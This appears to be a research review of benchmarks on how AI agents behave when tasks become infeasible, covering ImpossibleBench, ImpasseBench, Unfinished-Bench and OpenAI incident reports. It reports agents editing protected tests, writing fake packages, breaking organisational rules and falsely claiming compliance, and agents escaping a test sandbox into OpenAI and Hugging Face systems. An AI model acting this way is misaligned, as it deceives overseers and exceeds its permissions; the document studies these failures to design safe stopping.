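Newer models cheat much less on ImpossibleBench's tasks, at least when they are told that the task is impossible. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the repository tasks. No agent edited the protected tests in the 150 runs without a claim of permission. In another 52 runs, a forged message said that a person had authorised the edit, and agents made it in 3. But every run began with a statement that no change to the code could satisfy the tests, so the agents did not have to discover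 this themselves.

The prompt also affected how Fable ended its runs. Under Zhang's own prompt, it handed the problem to a person in all 6 runs with no mention of other agents or permission. It did so in none of the 7 runs that used the same tools but wording adapted from ImpossibleBench, which tells the agent to stop if the tests are flawed. A developer who wants a report should ask for one, because an agent told to stop may do nothing more.

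### Recognising that a tool is missing

An agent could save the most work by recognising an infeasible task before starting it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether nine models could do this on 1,036 infeasible tasks. They created these tasks by running three strong models on solvable ones and removing the tools that every successful run had used. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. The nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible and reply with a stop signal if it was not.

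GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, the lowest rate of any model, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best at completing the original, solvable tasks but still went ahead on 54.6% of the infeasible ones. A high score on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will recognise an impossible one.

Going ahead with a task that could not be completed used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. But when Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand, they found that in 91 of them the model wrote a final answer without calling any of the tools it needed. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. A step limit would not catch this failure, because the run is short and looks successful.

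Qwen3.5-122B alone went ahead on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks, but the rate fell to 2.6% when it only planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues think that planning makes the model list the capabilities it needs before it calls a tool. A planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so developers should also check how many feasible tasks the pair rejects.

Extra reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model sometimes suggested outside services the user could try when it should have stopped.

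### Coding agents that get stuck partway

Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench, a benchmark of tasks that become infeasible partway through. They took 102 software repair tasks from ten projects and introduced 12 kinds of fault into the agent's working environment.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent has no permission to change the source files | Try the permitted fixes, then ask for help |
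| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent cannot read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice and then recovers | Try again |
| Mistaken task | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps. For all but temporary faults, a program marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what kind of problem it faced. The researchers could then tell whether an agent had stopped too early or persisted too long, which they could not have done by checking only the final repair.

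When the agent met a lasting barrier, it gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average within about eight steps. Yet in 33.5% of runs it kept going until it had used all 80 steps. It could have ended these runs honestly, because even the basic tools let an agent finish with a note that it had not verified the repair.

In a second set of runs, the agents also had a tool for handing the task to a person, and were told to use it for lasting problems they could not fix. Calling the tool ended the run, so an agent could not ask for help and then carry on anyway, as some agents did in AuthorizationBench. The table gives the results for lasting barriers.

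| Model | Used all its steps, without the tool | Used all its steps, with the tool | Made an unsafe request, without the tool | Handed over, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 0.6% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 3.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 49.4% |
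| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 93.7% |

Chen and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both times. Adding the tool and its instruction cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also cut the share with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence from 3.89% (166 runs) to 0.68% (29 runs). The tool and the instruction were added together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

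Every unsafe request in these pairs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, and Chen and colleagues conclude that over-persistence leads agents to try unsafe workarounds. Differences between models complicate that conclusion. Haiku used up its budget most often but almost never made an unsafe request, while Sol always stopped by itself but made an unsafe request in 4.1% of runs. A step limit would therefore save money with Haiku but do little to prevent Sol's unsafe requests.

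The models also persisted in different ways. When the connection to the working environment failed permanently, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls were exact repeats, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. A monitor that counts identical calls would soon detect Kimi's persistence but could miss Haiku's.

The tool caused a few premature stops. One temporary fault cleared after two failed calls, but in ten runs agents handed it over without repairing anything. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Requiring a few retries, which is the safeguard against an EARLY stop, would prevent most of these premature stops.

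Qwen3-Coder 30B mostly ignored the tool. It usually declared the task complete and marked the repair as unverified, which was honest, but it did not ask anyone to fix the fault. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. When the tool results matched a known pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, the monitor added a reminder to review what work was still possible. It also offered a partly completed report.

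On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs with a handover from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then repaired the fault and let the agent resume, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without a fault barely changed. This is good evidence that stopping can help get a task done if somebody responds. But the agent still failed to hand over in most of the runs that needed it, and the results come from only one model.

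The usefulness of a handover also depends on its report. A language model rated 3,149 of the reports and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Almost all the reports identified the fault and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. Kimi handed over often, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient, compared with 86.9% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely handed over.

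### When a way to stop is not enough

The tool helped with some lasting barriers but not all. When the agent lacked permission to change the source files, the share of runs with an appropriate ending rose from 17.9% to 72.9%. That share fell from 43.9% to 39.8% when a software package was unavailable, a difference that could be due to chance.

Matter studied missing packages in more detail, using small projects that needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or altered the tests. Without countermeasures, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each did one or the other in all 16 runs.

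| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A general policy against cheating, and the tool | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| The same, with a rule against replacing packages | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| A direct instruction not to replace packages and to stop | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The direct instruction, with a tool that ends the run | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

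Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only countermeasure, probably because writing a missing package can look like ordinary setup work, unlike guessing a password. In an earlier experiment, one agent acknowledged a rule against substitutes but then wrote a fake package, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

The most effective countermeasures named the exact workaround, so somebody had to think of it beforehand. A HAZOP could help a team anticipate such workarounds, for instance by applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the step that installs a package.

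The direct instruction stopped Qwen from cheating in 13 runs, but in all 13 Qwen kept going until it reached the step limit. When Qwen also had a tool for ending the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs.

The harness can also undo the benefit. Matter tried the strongest countermeasure in Repo2Run, an existing agent for setting up software, and all 16 runs still cheated. Presenting the tools in the model's usual format reduced the number of cheating runs only to 13. Cheating stopped after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a message that reminded the agent after every step to make the tests pass. The samples are small and cover only two kinds of missing package, but these differences are too large to be mostly chance.

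### When a rule blocks the goal

In an office, a rule is more likely than a technical fault to stop an agent, and the forbidden action may still work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios set in seven imaginary organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each, the agent can fully reach the user's goal only by changing something that a rule protects, such as a payment that still needs a signature. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent should do the permitted part of the work, stop and report.

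The rule appears in either an internal document or the user's request. The researchers ran each version with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the prompt includes an instruction to work until the task is done, and the user's message ends with an instruction not to leave it unfinished. If the agent stops early, the harness prompts it to continue, up to six times. The study covered 12 open models and 13,968 runs.

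| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Hardly any of the models were close to these averages. Without persistence, six models broke the rule in the document in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. The next table shows three models from each group. Its last column comes from versions of the tasks with no rule, where the agent was free to act.

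| Model | Broke the document's rule, without persistence | With persistence | Acted when there was no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 93.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 94.3% |

The last column matters because a model could avoid violations by doing very little. GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule, yet it acted in 94.3% of the tasks where it was allowed to. At least among these models, switching models would reduce violations far more than removing the instructions to persist.

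Agents that broke a document's rule had usually read it. With persistence, 98.3% of these violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, a language model found that the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Putting the same rule in the user's request worked much better. Without persistence, it reduced gpt-oss-120b's violation rate from 64.9% to 12.9%. A harness that copied the relevant rules into the request might have a similar effect.

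The sample contained 178 violations that happened only when the agent persisted, and some of these broke rules in the user's request. In 52 of the 178, the agent found the normal route closed and then used an emergency option in a situation that did not meet the conditions for it. In another 37, it carried out the forbidden action as a test or by mistake. A team should now look for such tests routinely, although the one in the gym worksheet was identified only in hindsight.

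A harness can cause a violation by telling an agent to continue after it has safely stopped. In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B tried to sign under someone else's name, and when the tool refused, it stopped and correctly reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. The harness told it to continue. After the second such message, the agent noted that the emergency option was for payments the bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model still refused to pay after six such messages.

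Repeated messages explain at most half of the extra violations, because the agent committed the other half before the harness had sent any. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly between runs where the harness sent only a neutral notice, with no instruction to continue, and runs without persistence. Urging the agent to finish therefore seems to matter more than giving it an extra turn.

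In 60 of the 178 sampled violations, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had followed the rule. Gemma 4 26B did this in 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B did it in none of its 10.

Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used a single harness. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a very different result for two versions of GPT-5.6. The 14 tasks included coding invoices and processing refunds. Each task had one item that the agent could not complete within the rules, and a forbidden tool that would have completed it. In all 840 runs, the agent set the item aside and did not use the tool.

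The tasks were easier in two ways. The prompt contained the rules and instructions for handling the item, such as suspending an invoice that had no contract. The temptation was weak, because the agent learned in only 30 runs, while the item was still open, that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target. No violations in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. Still, the study suggests that these models can stop reliably when they are told exactly how to handle the part they cannot complete.

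### Infeasible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

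The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. OpenAI says only that some of the 198 tasks may have no known solution, and nobody has shown that all of them were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the first figure in METR's report begins with an agent that receives an impossible task and gets stuck.

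Some agents also kept working for days after they had an answer, not realising they could stop. They had obtained the answer by cheating and believed that the grading program would check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the extra work did not raise their scores.

A task can also be impossible by accident. In May, OpenAI trained an agent on a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but the agent had no internet access. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried to get around the restriction. Comparing the task with the agent's permissions before the run would have revealed the problem.

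OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks whose persistence caused trouble. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post its results only on Slack, but a benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, a step that earlier models had given up on.

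OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from its failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and added a monitor that can pause a session. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced tighter isolation, more monitoring and stricter alignment requirements throughout training. These measures should make unsafe persistence less common or easier to catch, but they do not establish what an agent should gain by stopping. Under the incentive model, that gain appears to be just as important.

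### How the results fit the requirements for a safe stop

The experiments provide much better evidence for some of the requirements than for others.

| Requirement | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises that it is stuck | Strong for faults that produce clear errors; weaker for judgements made before starting | Faults that look like success |
| Its instructions allow it to stop | A direct rule in the prompt works better than a general policy or a document | Workarounds that nobody thought to name |
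| It has a channel for stopping | Large improvements for most models, none for some kinds of fault | How much of the effect comes from the instructions |
| Training and grading do not punish stopping | Indirect, from OpenAI's account | None of the experiments changed how a model was trained |
| The harness does not restart the run | Messages to continue preceded up to half of the extra violations | Whether models trained for long tasks need such messages at all |
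| Outside systems are left consistent | None | Almost everything |
| A person receives a usable report | Most reports identify the fault, but many omit progress and some are false | How people respond to the reports |

The experiments' scoring did not test consistency. ImpasseBench examined the saved repair, and Unfinished-Bench checked whether the protected item had changed, so an agent could pass either test and still leave other work half done. Researchers could test consistency by giving an agent a task like moving twelve meetings and checking whether every meeting still has a room when the agent stops.
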